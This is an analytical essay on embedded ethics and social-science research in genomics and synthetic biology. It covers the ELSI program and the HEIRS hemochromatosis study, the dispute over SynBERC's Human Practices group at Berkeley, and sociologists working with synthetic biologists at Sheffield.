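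A better sign of influence is a 1995 article in *Science* on genetic discrimination by health insurers, subtitled "an urgent need for reform". Lori Andrews, the ethics program's chair, and Francis Collins, the director of the genome center, wrote it with three others a year before Congress acted, though the two fell out over the working group soon after it appeared. The article makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show how much came from ELSI research and how much from Collins's own standing in Washington.

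The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 extended protection against genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment. Dolan and colleagues list it among the "concrete policy outcomes" of ELSI research. NHGRI says more cautiously that scholarship on privacy and discrimination "contributed momentum". NHGRI's claim is easier to defend, because legislators had been proposing such laws since the genome project began in 1990, and most states had passed their own before Congress did.

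The newest ELSI evidence also gave little support to the idea that discrimination was common. In October 2007, while the House-passed bill was waiting in the Senate, Hall, Barton and colleagues (2007) reported in *Genetic screening for iron overload* that they could not verify a single problem with health insurance or employment among 832 participants in the hemochromatosis study. According to Relias Media's *Future insurability is an issue for genetic subjects*, Mark Hall, a law professor, had already concluded from earlier research that health insurers seldom discriminated on genetic grounds and that public fears exceeded the reality.

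Congress could still have had good reason to pass the law, since people who fear losing their insurance may refuse a useful test even if the fear is mistaken. ELSI scholars had helped make genetic discrimination a national issue, though some of them later found that it was rare. It is reasonable to credit the program with helping put the subject before Congress, but it would be hard to show that its findings led Congress to pass the law.

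The third claim is the best documented. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene. ELSI researchers had studied how such patents might limit research and patients' access to tests. An advisory committee to the health secretary drew on their findings in a report, and Dolan and colleagues say the report became part of the evidence in the case.

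Even here the research probably influenced the debate around the case more than the ruling. The justices had to decide whether a gene separated from the body is an invention or a product of nature, and a study of patients' access to testing can't settle that. Still, gene patenting was the issue the old working group had missed. Grantees took it up, and a committee in the health secretary's office, which lasted only until 2011, gave their work an official audience, much as the 1996 evaluators had hoped.

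The program's influence is more plausible for rules on genome research itself. NHGRI reports that NIH used ELSI research on privacy when it wrote its policy on sharing genomic data. NIH both funded the research and wrote the policy, so the findings didn't have to go through Congress or a court.

### The ethicists in the hemochromatosis study

The Hemochromatosis and Iron Overload Screening Study (HEIRS) followed the 1996 discovery of a gene for hemochromatosis. Doctors can prevent organ damage from the disease by drawing blood at intervals. One of Karabin's interviewees recalled that genome scientists saw hemochromatosis as a "poster child" for genetics in medicine, with few ethical complications.

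The experts who met in March 1997 to consider screening the whole population were less enthusiastic, according to NHGRI's *Hereditary Hemochromatosis*. They thought that for the general population a genetic test had no advantage over measuring iron in the blood, and that it brought "unnecessary risk" of psychological, social and economic harm. They also didn't know how often people with the mutations became ill.

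NIH responded with a larger study. In December 1998, its National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute issued a call for proposals titled *Iron Overload and Hereditary Hemochromatosis Study*. The institute wanted research on how common the disease was, what caused it, and its "potential clinical, personal and societal impact", so ethics was part of the plan before anyone had won a contract.

The same call set the ethicists' questions, quantitative method and timetable, in detail that Karabin and colleagues consider unusual for the time. The ethicists were to find out whether people accepted genetic screening, whether they suffered discrimination or stigma, and how the results affected them and their families. They had some freedom within these limits. The call did not closely define their "assessments", and the HEIRS Study protocol lists a substudy on "qualitative effects" and another comparing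 the acceptability of DNA tests with that of blood markers.

Starting in March 2001, the study tested 101,168 patients at five centers, four in the United States and one in Canada. It identified 2,253 people who might be at risk and offered them a clinical examination, which 1,677 accepted. Of these, 1,154 filled in a first questionnaire, and 832 answered another about insurance and work a year later.

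Hall and colleagues found 24 people in this last group who reported a problem they blamed on the disease. They reached 17 of them by telephone and could verify three cases, two involving life insurance and one long-term care insurance. All three people had high iron levels but none of the mutations the study tested for, so these were not cases of genetic discrimination in the usual sense. Even if all seven people they could not reach had real problems, the rate would have been only 1.2 percent.

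The results were similar for people at the highest genetic risk, who have two copies of a mutation called C282Y, as most hemochromatosis patients do. The study newly identified 252 such people, and none of the 153 who answered the later questionnaire had a verified problem. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit).

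A year is also a short time to watch for lost insurance or jobs, and Hall and colleagues did not know how many participants had applied for new insurance. They cited an earlier study in which 20 percent of hemochromatosis patients reported discrimination, on average four and a half years after diagnosis. Those patients were already under treatment, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Existing state and federal laws may also explain the absence of problems with health insurance and employment, because they protected people much better in those areas than in life insurance.

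*Twenty-Five Years of Contemplating Genotype-Based Hereditary Hemochromatosis Population Screening* reports that more than half of the study's participants with two copies of C282Y worried about their result. However, changes in their general and mental health were much like those of other participants.

These findings left out people who would have refused screening. The same review describes a separate program that offered the test to 17,638 high-school students, about a third of whom took it. The program found no significant change in anxiety among the students it tested. A survey of only those students would make the test look very acceptable, but it would not explain why the other two thirds did not take it. Some may have objected, and others may not have returned a form.

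### Whether embedding narrowed the ethics

In 2005 the American College of Physicians found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening the general population, and in 2006 a federal panel on preventive medicine advised against it. Karabin and colleagues credit the embedded ethics research with informing this advice, but Hall and colleagues did not publish the ethics team's results on discrimination until October 2007, and their paper cites the 2005 guideline. Other findings from the team may have circulated earlier. The clinical side of HEIRS is a more likely influence, because it had finished screening patients by 2003 and could report how many of those with the mutations were ill.

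The ethics findings also favored screening, since participants generally accepted the test and very few reported harm from it. The advice against screening therefore isn't evidence that the embedded ethicists held genomics back.

Karabin and colleagues argue that embedding narrowed what ethicists could do. On their account, HEIRS turned broad questions about whether and on what terms genetic screening should go ahead into survey questions about patients' experience of it. The answers could remove an obstacle to screening but could hardly stop it. The HEIRS scientists used the survey results in roughly this way, to remove an obstacle. In 2000, before HEIRS had screened anyone, NHGRI recommended the arrangement as a model for future screening studies.

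Like HEIRS, the cystic fibrosis studies of the early 1990s ran at several sites and joined ethical questions to a clinical test. But the ELSI program had helped pay for them through grants for studies that researchers designed themselves, and ethical and social questions were their main purpose. In HEIRS, those questions were one aim among many. This supports the view that the ethicists lost influence, though the contract may have mattered more than their place inside the study. A government contract specifies what every bidder must deliver, and the call for proposals set the scientists' task as well as the ethicists'. NIH could have embedded the same ethicists and let them write their own questions.

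The outcome of HEIRS counts against the strongest version of the argument, that the whole exercise served to move genetic screening into the clinic. The study was a real test of screening, and doctors did not adopt screening for the general population afterwards. The ethicists could also have reported bad news. Before the study, critics had suggested that 5 percent of the people identified by screening might face discrimination, or about 28,000 people in a program that screened 100 million. A survey result close to that would have been a serious argument against screening. The funders had to approve the paper on discrimination before publication, which could have mattered if the survey had found such a result, but there is no sign that they used this power to change the findings.

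Evidence that a test does little harm also helps patients if the test turns out to be worth having. Delatycki and Allen (2024), in *Population Screening for Hereditary Haemochromatosis*, have reopened the question of whether this one is. They point out that the disease develops over decades, that treatment is effective, and that blood banks can generally use the blood that doctors draw. If health authorities change their minds, the HEIRS surveys will be among the best evidence on the social risks, although they would still provide little information about people who don't want to know their genetic risk.

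### Later consortia

NHGRI used the model in larger and longer projects. The Electronic Medical Records and Genomics (eMERGE) Network ran from 2007 to 2023 and linked genetic data to patients' medical records. The Clinical Sequencing Evidence-Generating Research (CSER) consortium studied the use of DNA sequencing in patient care from 2011 to 2023. Both included ethics researchers, who could tell the scientists about problems while the work was under way.

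Dolan and colleagues report practical obstacles to such exchanges between ethicists and scientists, including time pressure, gaps in what each side knows about the other's work, and the scientists' greater power. An ethicist who joins the weekly call can comment on a consent form before patients sign it, but she may have only a few days to do so and no authority to delay enrollment.

Embedded research receives a small share of the ELSI budget, which suggests that it has not displaced independent grants. That share may understate the amount of embedded work, however, because the scientific projects can pay for some of it themselves. The practice is still spreading to new subjects. Hutter's May 2026 update describes a consortium exploring machine-learning tools to predict how harmful genetic variants lead to disease. The consortium's stated purpose includes addressing the ethical, legal and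 social implications of using those tools in medicine.

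## The Human Practices group at a Berkeley synthetic biology center

The critics at a synthetic biology center led from Berkeley, California, largely defined their own jobs, whereas the ethicists in the hemochromatosis study worked on questions their funder had set. Synthetic biologists design genetic parts and put them into cells to make the cells do something new. In an early success, Jay Keasling's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, engineered microbes to make the precursor of a malaria drug that otherwise has to be extracted from a plant.

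In 2006 Keasling became director of the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), which joined laboratories at Berkeley, MIT, Harvard and other universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF) made its award conditional on an ethics component. According to *Bio-fabrication* (Bennett 2011), Keasling and his colleagues readily accepted the condition and invited Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, to design and help lead the component. Rabinow brought in Gaymon Bennett, who had worked on the ethics of stem cell research.

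Most of the inside detail comes from Bennett's book-length doctoral dissertation, which Rabinow supervised. Keasling and the center's administrative director, Kevin Costa, gave the other side's much shorter version to Jennifer Gollan of the New York Times. The campaign group GMWatch reposted her article as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). The two accounts agree on the main events and their dates but disagree about why they happened.

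### Cooperation and collaboration

Three of the center's four research divisions were technical, covering genetic parts, the devices built from them, and the host cells that would carry them. The fourth was Human Practices, which Rabinow and Bennett (2007), in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, described as an "integral and co-equal" component. They chose the name to avoid the word "implications", which the Human Genome Project's program had used. They thought the word suggested that the science came first and its social effects followed, even though governments were paying for synthetic biology precisely to change medicine and energy.

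Rabinow and Bennett also distinguished cooperation, in which people do separate tasks and pass on the results, from collaboration, in which they define the problem together. They thought collaboration might require everyone involved, including the biologists, to change "basic work habits".

The malaria project shows the difference between cooperation and collaboration. Keasling's laboratory engineered the microbes, and a nonprofit, OneWorld Health, was to get the drug to patients. Some public health experts worried that a cheap supply would lead to overuse and make the malaria parasite resistant sooner. A cooperating ethicist could write a good paper about this once the microbes worked, but a collaborating ethicist would have joined the discussion when the team was choosing its product and partners, and the team might then have treated resistance as one of the problems it had to solve.

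Rabinow and Bennett were asking much more of scientists than the genome program had, and they did so in difficult language. They wanted to build ethical "equipment", meaning a set of practices that connects a factual claim, an emotion and an ethical aim. Their example was the protection of research subjects in the United States. The claim was that people are autonomous, the emotion was outrage at the Tuskegee syphilis study, and the aim was to prevent such abuse by requiring informed consent. In 2007 they had no comparable procedure for synthetic biology, and they proposed to invent one with the biologists.

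The aim of the new equipment would be "flourishing", their translation of an ancient Greek word for a good life. They did not want to judge research only by its contribution to health, wealth or security.

Bennett later listed the rules the group had drawn from its work. One was to stay "second-order", which meant studying how the biologists defined and answered their questions instead of answering those questions for them. For instance, a second-order observer who was asked whether a modified bacterium was safe might examine why the engineers thought of safety as someone else's job. Another rule was to speak frankly, even when nobody was likely to act on what was said. Bennett admits that both biologists and fellow social scientists found the group's attention to people's habits "trivial, irritating, and beside the point".

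### Security and preparedness

Rabinow's most concrete concern was that someone could order harmless-looking pieces of DNA from commercial suppliers and assemble them into a dangerous virus. He told Gollan that the suppliers could not know what the sequences would do once assembled. He said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and preparedness in internal memorandums, published papers and private conversations with Keasling, and that the center had largely ignored his proposals. Gollan's article does not quote the memorandums, so it is hard to judge whether they contained anything a laboratory could have adopted.

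SynBERC answered that its laboratories used the same kinds of DNA and proteins that biologists had used since the 1970s. Keasling said that synthetic biologists policed themselves diligently, and he called the idea of a terrorist buying customized sequences "kind of far-fetched". The point about materials was a reasonable defense of the center's own experiments, but Rabinow worried mainly about what people elsewhere could do with the techniques and public databases. Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University who was not involved in the dispute, also told Gollan that a terrorist or deranged individual might create and release a deadly virus.

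The group had a theoretical reason for not offering a standard risk assessment. Bennett argued that a risk is a danger that somebody has made calculable, which requires a record of past events. Synthetic biology had no record of serious accidents or attacks, and the worst possibilities were improbable but would be extremely harmful. He therefore doubted that the usual methods would help much, and the group emphasized preparing for events that nobody could predict.

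That position is defensible, but preparedness also requires someone to act. Participating companies asked Rabinow's team for advice on how to communicate with the public in a disaster. Costa said the team never provided it, and that Rabinow never produced a practical handbook that scientists or companies could understand. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that a public communication plan was not his responsibility.

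### The review of March 2010

NSF sent reviewers to the center every year. At the 2010 meetings, Rabinow had ten minutes to present a year's work. He used a quotation from the sociologist Max Weber to argue that new sciences come from new connections between problems, not between things. He also argued that the group could not know in advance what the next phase of its work would produce. Bennett presented his own plans at the same meetings and writes that their point "remained unclear to almost everyone in attendance, perhaps most importantly to me". He had reason to describe his presentation more favorably, so his account is good evidence that the biologists were not solely responsible for the trouble.

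About three weeks later, the reviewers recommended that NSF continue funding SynBERC, but they listed six threats to its future, two of which concerned Human Practices. According to Gollan, NSF wrote that parts of the research on security and risk seemed "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental" and that "a change in leadership will be necessary". Bennett reports that renewing the center's funding depended on removing Rabinow as head of the division.

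He attributes the decision to members of the center's industrial advisory board. In his account, they objected to Rabinow's insistence that publicly funded research should serve flourishing rather than prosperity, and they helped arrange his removal in private talks with NSF. An NSF spokeswoman declined to discuss the reasons with Gollan. Keasling said that Rabinow had failed to communicate his plans or carry them out, and that "it became clear over time that he wasn't going to do the job".

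Keasling's explanation is hard to reconcile with what his administrators wrote in 2010. Bennett quotes their reply to the review, which said they were "surprised by the nature and urgency of this criticism" and that the reviewers had not raised it during the visit or in earlier annual reports. Keasling may have had private doubts that the administrators didn't share or preferred not to put in writing. In *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* (2012), a review of Rabinow and Bennett's later book for an advocacy group's blog, Daniel Sharp called the removal "mysterious and largely unexplained". NSF gave a reason, but it has never explained why a new complaint immediately became a condition of funding.

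The complaint had some substance, since "primarily observational" is a reasonably fair description of second-order work. Bennett objected that the reviewers never defined the "bio-risk" they wanted the group to address, and that they overlooked its publications, including an article on security in *Nature Biotechnology* a few months earlier. But the reviewers had asked for attention to risk in the laboratories' everyday practice, which a journal article doesn't provide.

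### Bennett at the BIOFAB

Meanwhile, Bennett was working inside the BIOFAB, a new facility meant to manufacture standard genetic parts. NSF gave it $1.2 million for two years, and it opened in January 2010 with a team of seven. The bioengineers Drew Endy of Stanford and Adam Arkin of Berkeley directed it. Bennett became its director of Human Practices and attended the weekly meetings. When a reviewer asked Endy about having an embedded ethicist, Endy replied that Bennett was not one but "a member of the BIOFAB".

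The directors gave Bennett generous access without settling what he was there to do. One said publicly that Bennett would keep the bioengineers "from slipping into nerd rapture". The other said privately that he wanted Bennett around because "it was useful".

Bennett agreed with Endy to write a series of short reports. When he delivered the first in February 2010, Endy asked for more accessible language and a less critical tone. Arkin passed it on to people in his laboratory. Only one colleague at the BIOFAB, the biologist Vivek Mutalik, read it closely, and he sent it to colleagues in India. The second report discussed iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Endy asked Bennett not to circulate it yet, because its tone might damage relations with the competition. Endy thought the third report, about giving away the BIOFAB's technology, was too complicated for technical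 readers.

In January 2011 Endy told Bennett he was worried about the unfinished reports because he would have to justify Bennett's position to the funders. Bennett reminded him that he was still waiting for comments. Bennett completed all three reports by the annual review in March, although he had come to think that his questions in the daily meetings mattered more.

According to Bennett, Endy also made a more substantial offer, saying several times that he wanted Bennett to make decisions for the BIOFAB about matters such as licensing, safety and legal responsibility. Few embedded critics get such an invitation, and it could have given Bennett direct influence over how the staff did their work. But Bennett was more interested in what kind of biologists the staff should become, which nobody had asked him to help decide.

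In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had put a synthetic genome into a bacterium, and Bennett tried to discuss what the work meant for ideas about nature. Arkin was intrigued at first, then annoyed, and told him that the BIOFAB should not offer opinions on such themes. Endy was more supportive at a hearing of the president's bioethics commission. When a panelist dismissed Bennett's question about whether synthetic biology raised anything new, Endy asked the chair to return to it and pointed out that the internet was spreading biological knowledge and materials beyond established institutions. Endy had already written about the governance of synthetic genomics, so Bennett may not have needed to persuade him.

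Early in 2011 Bennett accepted a job at a research center in Seattle. The BIOFAB's annual report then listed him as a participant but did not mention his work. Endy told Bennett that he did not expect the role to continue, and that leaving the work out was easier than explaining why nobody would replace him. Bennett describes his departure as an "ethics of exit", a refusal to stay where truth and ethics had no connection to power. He was also finishing a doctorate, which together with the new job would have been reason enough to leave.

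### The Practices program under Endy and Palmer

The center invited Rabinow to help find his successor but then kept him out of the interviews. Bennett says Rabinow suggested three people. The center rejected one as too critical and another as too close to the security establishment. The third was Endy, who took over in September 2010 while remaining the center's strategic director. Rabinow stayed as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left. He told Gollan that he was fed up with the scientists' indifference to their responsibilities and had begun to worry about "how profoundly irresponsible these guys are".

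Endy hired Megan Palmer, a bioengineer from MIT, as associate director. She began with what she called a listening tour, asking the center's researchers what they wanted the program to cover. Endy renamed the division "Practices" and divided its work into safety training, ownership and sharing, community building, and a category called "mind the gaps", which was supposed to make room for the Berkeley group's critical research. Rabinow had asked for formal protection for that research, and Bennett says the group was willing to accept the category with that protection. At the 2011 meeting, where the group had declined to present, Endy replied "Nothing comes to mind" when an adviser asked him what else the category might include.

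Bennett thought putting two bioengineers in charge damaged the program's credibility as a critic. The objection is serious, because Endy was now responsible for both promoting and examining the center's science. But Rabinow himself had proposed Endy, one of the few senior scientists at the center who had spent much time with the group.

The new program was easier for a laboratory to use. *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, a 2013 conference abstract by Palmer and Endy, describes training in safety, security and intellectual property. Palmer and Endy also asked researchers to identify their own interests and uncertainties about the wider effects of their work. This was much closer to consultation than to what Rabinow wanted. The program became a lasting part of the center, and a later speaker biography from the National Academies calls it the "Policy and Practices component".

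### Explanations for the failure

Rabinow and Bennett's main explanation is unequal power. As Bundschuh points out in a German review of their book, the center expected them to understand biology but did not expect the biologists to understand them. Keasling, his staff and a small executive group made the important decisions. At a reception in Washington, one of the center's senior biologists casually asked Bennett how it felt to be "SynBERC's trophy wife". Bennett got along with him and did not think he meant to offend. The remark suggests that at least one scientist saw the group as decoration.

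But the biologists were also indifferent to the center itself. SynBERC divided about $5 million a year among 18 principal investigators, most of whom had well-funded laboratories and continued the research they would have done anyway. Few actively participated in the monthly calls about running the center, and one told Bennett that "SynBERC is a soap-opera". The center had so little influence over the laboratories that even an excellent safety handbook might have fared no better than Rabinow's memorandums.

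Costa blamed a lack of leadership. He said that the center had always wanted to carry out security proposals, but that nobody stepped forward to lead them, "whether it be Jay Keasling or Paul Rabinow". He thought the bioscientists were waiting for Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. His account is more believable because he was an administrator defending the center and had little reason to criticize its director. It also fits Bennett's evidence. The group refused on principle to become a source of routine advice, while the center and its companies thought they were paying for such advice, and nobody had settled the matter in 2006.

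The group's vocabulary made this worse. A biologist who wants to know whether to change a protocol will get little help from "second-order observation", and Endy's requests for plain language were fair. But the group could be clear when it wanted to. Its warning about mail-order DNA was easy to understand, and Keasling understood it and disagreed. The later program also provides a rough test, because bioengineers led it and it used ordinary language. If vocabulary had been the main obstacle, that program should have changed laboratory practice much more. In their abstract, Palmer and Endy describe training and plans to evaluate it, but report no such changes. The abstract is short, though, and training's effects on practice can take years to show.

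NSF's part in the failure probably mattered more than the vocabulary. It required SynBERC to have an ethics program and could threaten the whole center's funding, so it had more influence over the biologists than Rabinow did. Neither side describes any rule requiring laboratories to respond to the group's recommendations. When the reviewers found that the laboratories paid too little attention to risk, they held Rabinow responsible, although he had no authority over the laboratories. NSF could have asked each investigator to reply to his proposals in writing, which would have shown whether the proposals were usable and made them harder to ignore.

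The group had funding and access. Gollan reported that Rabinow was paid about $723,000 over five years, roughly 3 percent of the $23.3 million that NSF granted the center. The group was still marginalized, because nobody had to respond to its findings. It had avoided the usual form of co-optation by refusing to reassure the public on the center's behalf, but this also gave the center less reason to keep the group.

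### *Designing Human Practices* and its critics

Rabinow and Bennett gave their own account in *Designing human practices* (2012), which presents their work as a series of experiments. A chapter on the lessons of 2009 is subtitled "from discordancy to indeterminacy". They evidently believed that the collaboration was in trouble before NSF intervened. They concluded that collaboration under such unequal power would almost certainly fail unless the conditions changed fundamentally.

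Balmer and Bulpin, two British researchers sympathetic to the project, reported in a review that some synthetic biologists called the book deliberately obscure and others complained that it made embarrassing private matters public. They thought the charge of obscurity had some basis. The book is short but assumes readers know a good deal of theory and the group's earlier working papers, so someone who only wants to learn about synthetic biology is likely to struggle. They also agreed with critics who said Rabinow and Bennett had ignored much of the existing research on how science and society affect each other and had been uncharitable to some of the rest.

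Balmer and Bulpin still found much of the book practical. They especially valued its account of how everyday stubbornness, the division of grant money and NSF's management together kept the older model of ethics in place. Sharp was more impressed by the theory and found the case for a new approach "quite convincing". Neither review shows whether Rabinow's security proposals were good.

### Changes at the center

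The clearest changes were to the ethics program, which got a new leader, a new name and more practical work. NSF's criticism led to these changes, and they mostly went against what Rabinow wanted. Neither side reports that the biologists stopped or redesigned an experiment because of Human Practices, or that the center adopted a security rule from Rabinow's proposals. The training under Endy and Palmer did cover security, one of his main concerns, but NSF had also been asking for work on risk.

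Bennett rejects the word "failure". When the center's research director said he was sorry that the experiment had not succeeded, Bennett "vehemently disagreed", because the group had learned why such collaborations break down. That finding is useful to scholars of collaboration, but it did not make the laboratories any safer. The experiment also hurt other social scientists. Balmer and Bulpin report that scientists elsewhere began to use Rabinow's name as shorthand for their anxieties about working with them.

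## Social scientists in British synthetic biology

Britain's research councils, which distribute public money for research, began to expect social scientists in synthetic biology while Rabinow and Bennett were still working at Berkeley. In 2008 the councils invited universities to set up networks in the field. Their call highlighted the need to involve social science early, according to Balmer and Bulpin's *Left to their own devices* (2013). Four councils, including those for social science and the humanities, then funded seven networks. The University of Bristol's *New projects to raise UK profile in Synthetic Biology* put the total at almost £900,000 and promised a "strong social and ethical dimension". That was small compared with the roughly £19 million a year that the biology council alone was spending on synthetic biology and related research at about that time, according to *Synthetic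 biology in the view of European public funding organisations*.

The councils were trying to avoid a repeat of the public hostility to genetically modified crops. *Synthetic biology, water industry and the performance of an innovation barrier* (Molyneux-Hodgson and Balmer, 2013) reports that the councils wanted to learn from what scientists and officials saw as the "catastrophe" of genetic modification, and from the smoother introduction of nanotechnology. *Risk in synthetic biology* reports that some funders later claimed "responsible research and innovation" would speed up new technologies as well as make them safer. Under this policy, scientists are supposed to discuss risks and social concerns from the start of a project until its products reach the market.

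The councils later funded six larger research centers. The Nottingham center gave its social scientists space in the same building as the laboratories, according to *SBRC-Nottingham*, an account of the center's work. But the 2008 call had not made clear what social scientists were supposed to do. Jane Calvert and Paul Martin, two of those involved, suggested in 2009 that social scientists could be "contributors", who supply their own expertise, or "collaborators", who help shape the research.

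### Roles the scientists had in mind

In 2015 Calvert, Martin, Andrew Balmer and seven colleagues published an article on the roles they had taken on, or that scientists had given them. The same ten people returned to the subject in *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations* (Balmer, Calvert and colleagues, 2016). "Post-ELSI" describes attempts to collaborate with scientists instead of studying the consequences of their work from the outside. Between them, the ten had spent more than 48 years among synthetic biologists.

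They especially disliked being the "foreteller", the person who predicts harmful consequences because a funder requires it. Balmer and Kate Bulpin saw a version of this role at iGEM, the international student competition. In 2008 the organizers created a prize for "human practices", borrowing Rabinow's term, and asked teams whether the world would be safe if biology became easy to engineer. Two years later, students from the University of Sheffield interviewed members of other teams about ethics. Almost all said they had met no ethical problems and expected none, and one described ethics as "like a future prospective". The interviewees could treat ethics as forecasting and leave out their own laboratory work.

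In 2009 a group at Sheffield began a project to apply synthetic biology to water and sewage, with sociologists on the team. *This is the synthetic biology that is* (Liu, 2017) reviews the book that Balmer, Bulpin and Susan Molyneux-Hodgson wrote about the project. The scientists were confused when the sociologists took an active part. They thought the sociologists should speak for the public, explain the science to it, or mediate between the project's different groups.

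The project's leaders expected the sociologists, as mediators, to study the "innovation barrier" that supposedly kept university research out of the water industry, and to help their colleagues cross it. Molyneux-Hodgson and Balmer studied the barrier but concluded that their colleagues were helping to create it.

The sociologists had more success as advisers to Sheffield's iGEM team. The students treated Balmer as the equal of their science and engineering advisers and spent several hours a week on work he had helped them design. They also questioned him and Bulpin about their motives. The scientists on the main project had far less reason to give the sociologists such attention, since the sociologists had no authority over them.

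### The water project

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council paid for the Sheffield project under a scheme for adventurous work that might otherwise go unfunded. Molyneux-Hodgson was a co-investigator on the grant and had worked with several of the scientists before. She appointed Balmer, so he did not owe his job to the people he was studying.

For 18 months the sociologists visited laboratories and water facilities, sat in on project meetings, and attended "industry days", when the academics discussed their ideas with water companies. They conducted 14 interviews with their academic colleagues, at the beginning and end of the project. They also interviewed four research managers at water companies and six representatives of the Consumer Council for Water, which speaks for customers.

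The engineers had chosen two applications before the grant began. One was a faster test for disease-causing microbes in water, which they thought the public would accept. The other was a coating of engineered bacteria for the inside of pipes, meant to make water flow more smoothly and so reduce the risk of floods. The engineers expected people to be frightened of engineered bacteria in drinking water pipes, but they included the idea because the funding scheme was for adventurous research. One engineer recalled thinking, even then, that there was "never going to be the chance" that the industry would use any of it.

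Almost all the scientific work in the first year went into the microbe test. When the team turned to the pipes, it moved the idea from drinking water to sewers because the engineers thought negative public opinion would be "very hard to overcome". The move to sewers, which required different bacteria, was the clearest change in the engineering work, and it did not come from the sociologists' advice.

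At a later meeting, managers from the water companies joined the academics to propose bolder uses of synthetic biology. The managers enjoyed this and came up with some fanciful ideas. But the academics kept bringing up the industry's caution and the public's ignorance, partly to show the managers that they understood the business. The group examined each proposal for possible barriers, then voted for the two original projects, except that the pipes would now be in sewers. The academics' report on the meeting listed public "technophobia" among its main findings.

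Molyneux-Hodgson and Balmer argue that the engineers had assumed this barrier existed when they wrote the grant application, so it was not a finding. The project was supposed to test whether the barrier existed, but the team designed its experiments as if it did. The managers also seem to have been more open to new ideas than the engineers expected. In *Barriers* (Balmer, Bulpin and Molyneux-Hodgson, 2016), a chapter of the book on the project, one manager issues "an invitation to the world" to solve the industry's problems.

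The evidence supports the claim that an untested assumption shaped the research. It supports the broader claim that the project reinforced the barrier less well, because the engineers may have been right about the public. One of the project's leaders cited an earlier study in which people were comfortable with synthetic biology until the discussion turned to using it in the environment. Water companies also have legal duties to protect public health, which would have made them cautious whatever the engineers believed. To show that the engineers' pessimism mattered, someone would have had to ask customers and regulators about the drinking water idea and find them willing to consider it.

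Molyneux-Hodgson and Balmer published this analysis in October 2013, after the project had ended. They do not say whether they shared it with the engineers while the choice of pipes was still open. Balmer also described the supposed barrier on Policy@Manchester (2013), a university policy blog.

### The student team and its circuit diagrams

The six students on Sheffield's 2010 iGEM team worked under the same grant, so their project had to address a water industry problem. They decided to engineer *E. coli* bacteria to detect cholera. With Balmer and Bulpin, they also developed "sociotechnical circuits", maps of everything that influenced the project, drawn like electrical diagrams.

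The students wrote the people and equipment involved on colored sticky notes, arranged the notes to show how the people and equipment were connected, and then replaced each note with an electrical symbol. An adviser who had discouraged an idea became a resistor, and one who had helped the team settle on its final choice became an amplifier. The symbols were crude, since the same adviser might encourage one idea and discourage the next. Balmer and Bulpin thought this crudeness was useful because the students had to discuss what each person actually did.

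The student who had become the team's leader had been designing the DNA sequences alone. After the discussions about roles, he made a point of including two teammates. One teammate said that having "a valued purpose" gave them confidence. Balmer and Bulpin say that more people therefore contributed to the design, but they don't report that this changed the sequence.

Other habits did not change. The biologists stayed in the laboratory and the engineers worked on the mathematical model, although the competition was meant to teach each group some of the other's subject. The diagrams made this division easier to see, and the students decided it was sensible because they had so little time. Balmer and Bulpin concede that the exercise reinforced the division.

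At the final in Massachusetts, a judge asked how the human practices work had changed the project or improved its product. The students struggled to answer, because they had used it to examine how they worked together. The prize went to Imperial College London, whose team could show how talking to sociologists had affected its design. Sheffield won a bronze medal, its first.

The sociologists give two different accounts of how the exercise affected the students. In the 2013 article, they write that it protected the students' self-esteem by helping them see that better-funded teams had an advantage. In a passage from the later book that Liu quotes, they say they were "at least culpable in cultivating a more cynical attitude" and had promoted the idea that change was impossible. Both effects could easily have occurred together, since students who blame the system for a disappointing result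 may also stop believing that they can change it.

### Five rules for working together

The ten social scientists drew their 2016 rules from experiences like these. The first rule is to experiment jointly with new ways of collaborating. It is meant to stop scientists from adding a sociologist to a grant application at the last minute and then carrying on as before. The scientists should commit to changing some of their own routines before a funder awards the money, and the grant should include time for these changes. Social scientists should often refuse late invitations. At Sheffield, such a commitment could have required the engineers to check their beliefs about water customers before choosing which pipes to work on.

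The second rule is to take risks. Balmer and colleagues warn that universities give less credit for interdisciplinary publications, and that a junior researcher whose salary comes from a scientist's grant has the most to lose. They want funders, universities and project leaders to provide "practical protections", but they do not specify any. They also want social scientists to take more risks in how they present their work. They think it unfair that scientists demand plain language from others while leaving their own papers inaccessible to outsiders. But attempts to interest scientists in the academic literature usually end in frustration, so Balmer and colleagues suggest using art, design and other kinds of writing.

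Under the third rule, "collaborative reflexivity", everyone on a project should discuss how the collaboration is going, including whose contributions count and who is taking the risks. This is meant to keep social scientists from getting stuck as foretellers or "yes men".

The fourth rule is that partners should be open about goals they do not share. For example, a biologist may want a successful product while a sociologist wants to question whether the country needs it. Other researchers have recommended hiding such goals to some extent. Balmer and colleagues reply that hiding one's aims can become unbearable over several years, and that honesty is generally worth the risk even if it sometimes ends the relationship.

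They call the last rule neighborliness, which means staying close to people while disagreeing with them openly, and paying attention to who has less power. It is a defense against pressure to "get on board" with a project or "be more positive". It also allows social scientists to leave a collaboration that isn't working rather than "suffer unendingly" in it.

These rules mostly depend on goodwill. Only the first two require much of the people who control money and jobs, and none of the five requires a scientist to answer a particular criticism. Balmer and colleagues acknowledge that the way universities, funders and governments distribute power will hinder neighborly relations, and that social scientists have to empathize with powerful colleagues who seldom empathize with them in return.

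### Whether the science changed

Liu observes that the "changing practices" in the title of the Sheffield book are those of the sociologists, who tried new methods, moved between roles and examined their own feelings about the work. They admit that they never quite became joint producers of knowledge in synthetic biology. Liu does report one change in how engineers thought. A chemical engineer and a water engineer were reminded that bacteria are living organisms and not just particles suspended in water, and were glad to learn some microbiology. However, they could have learned this from the project's microbiologists alone.

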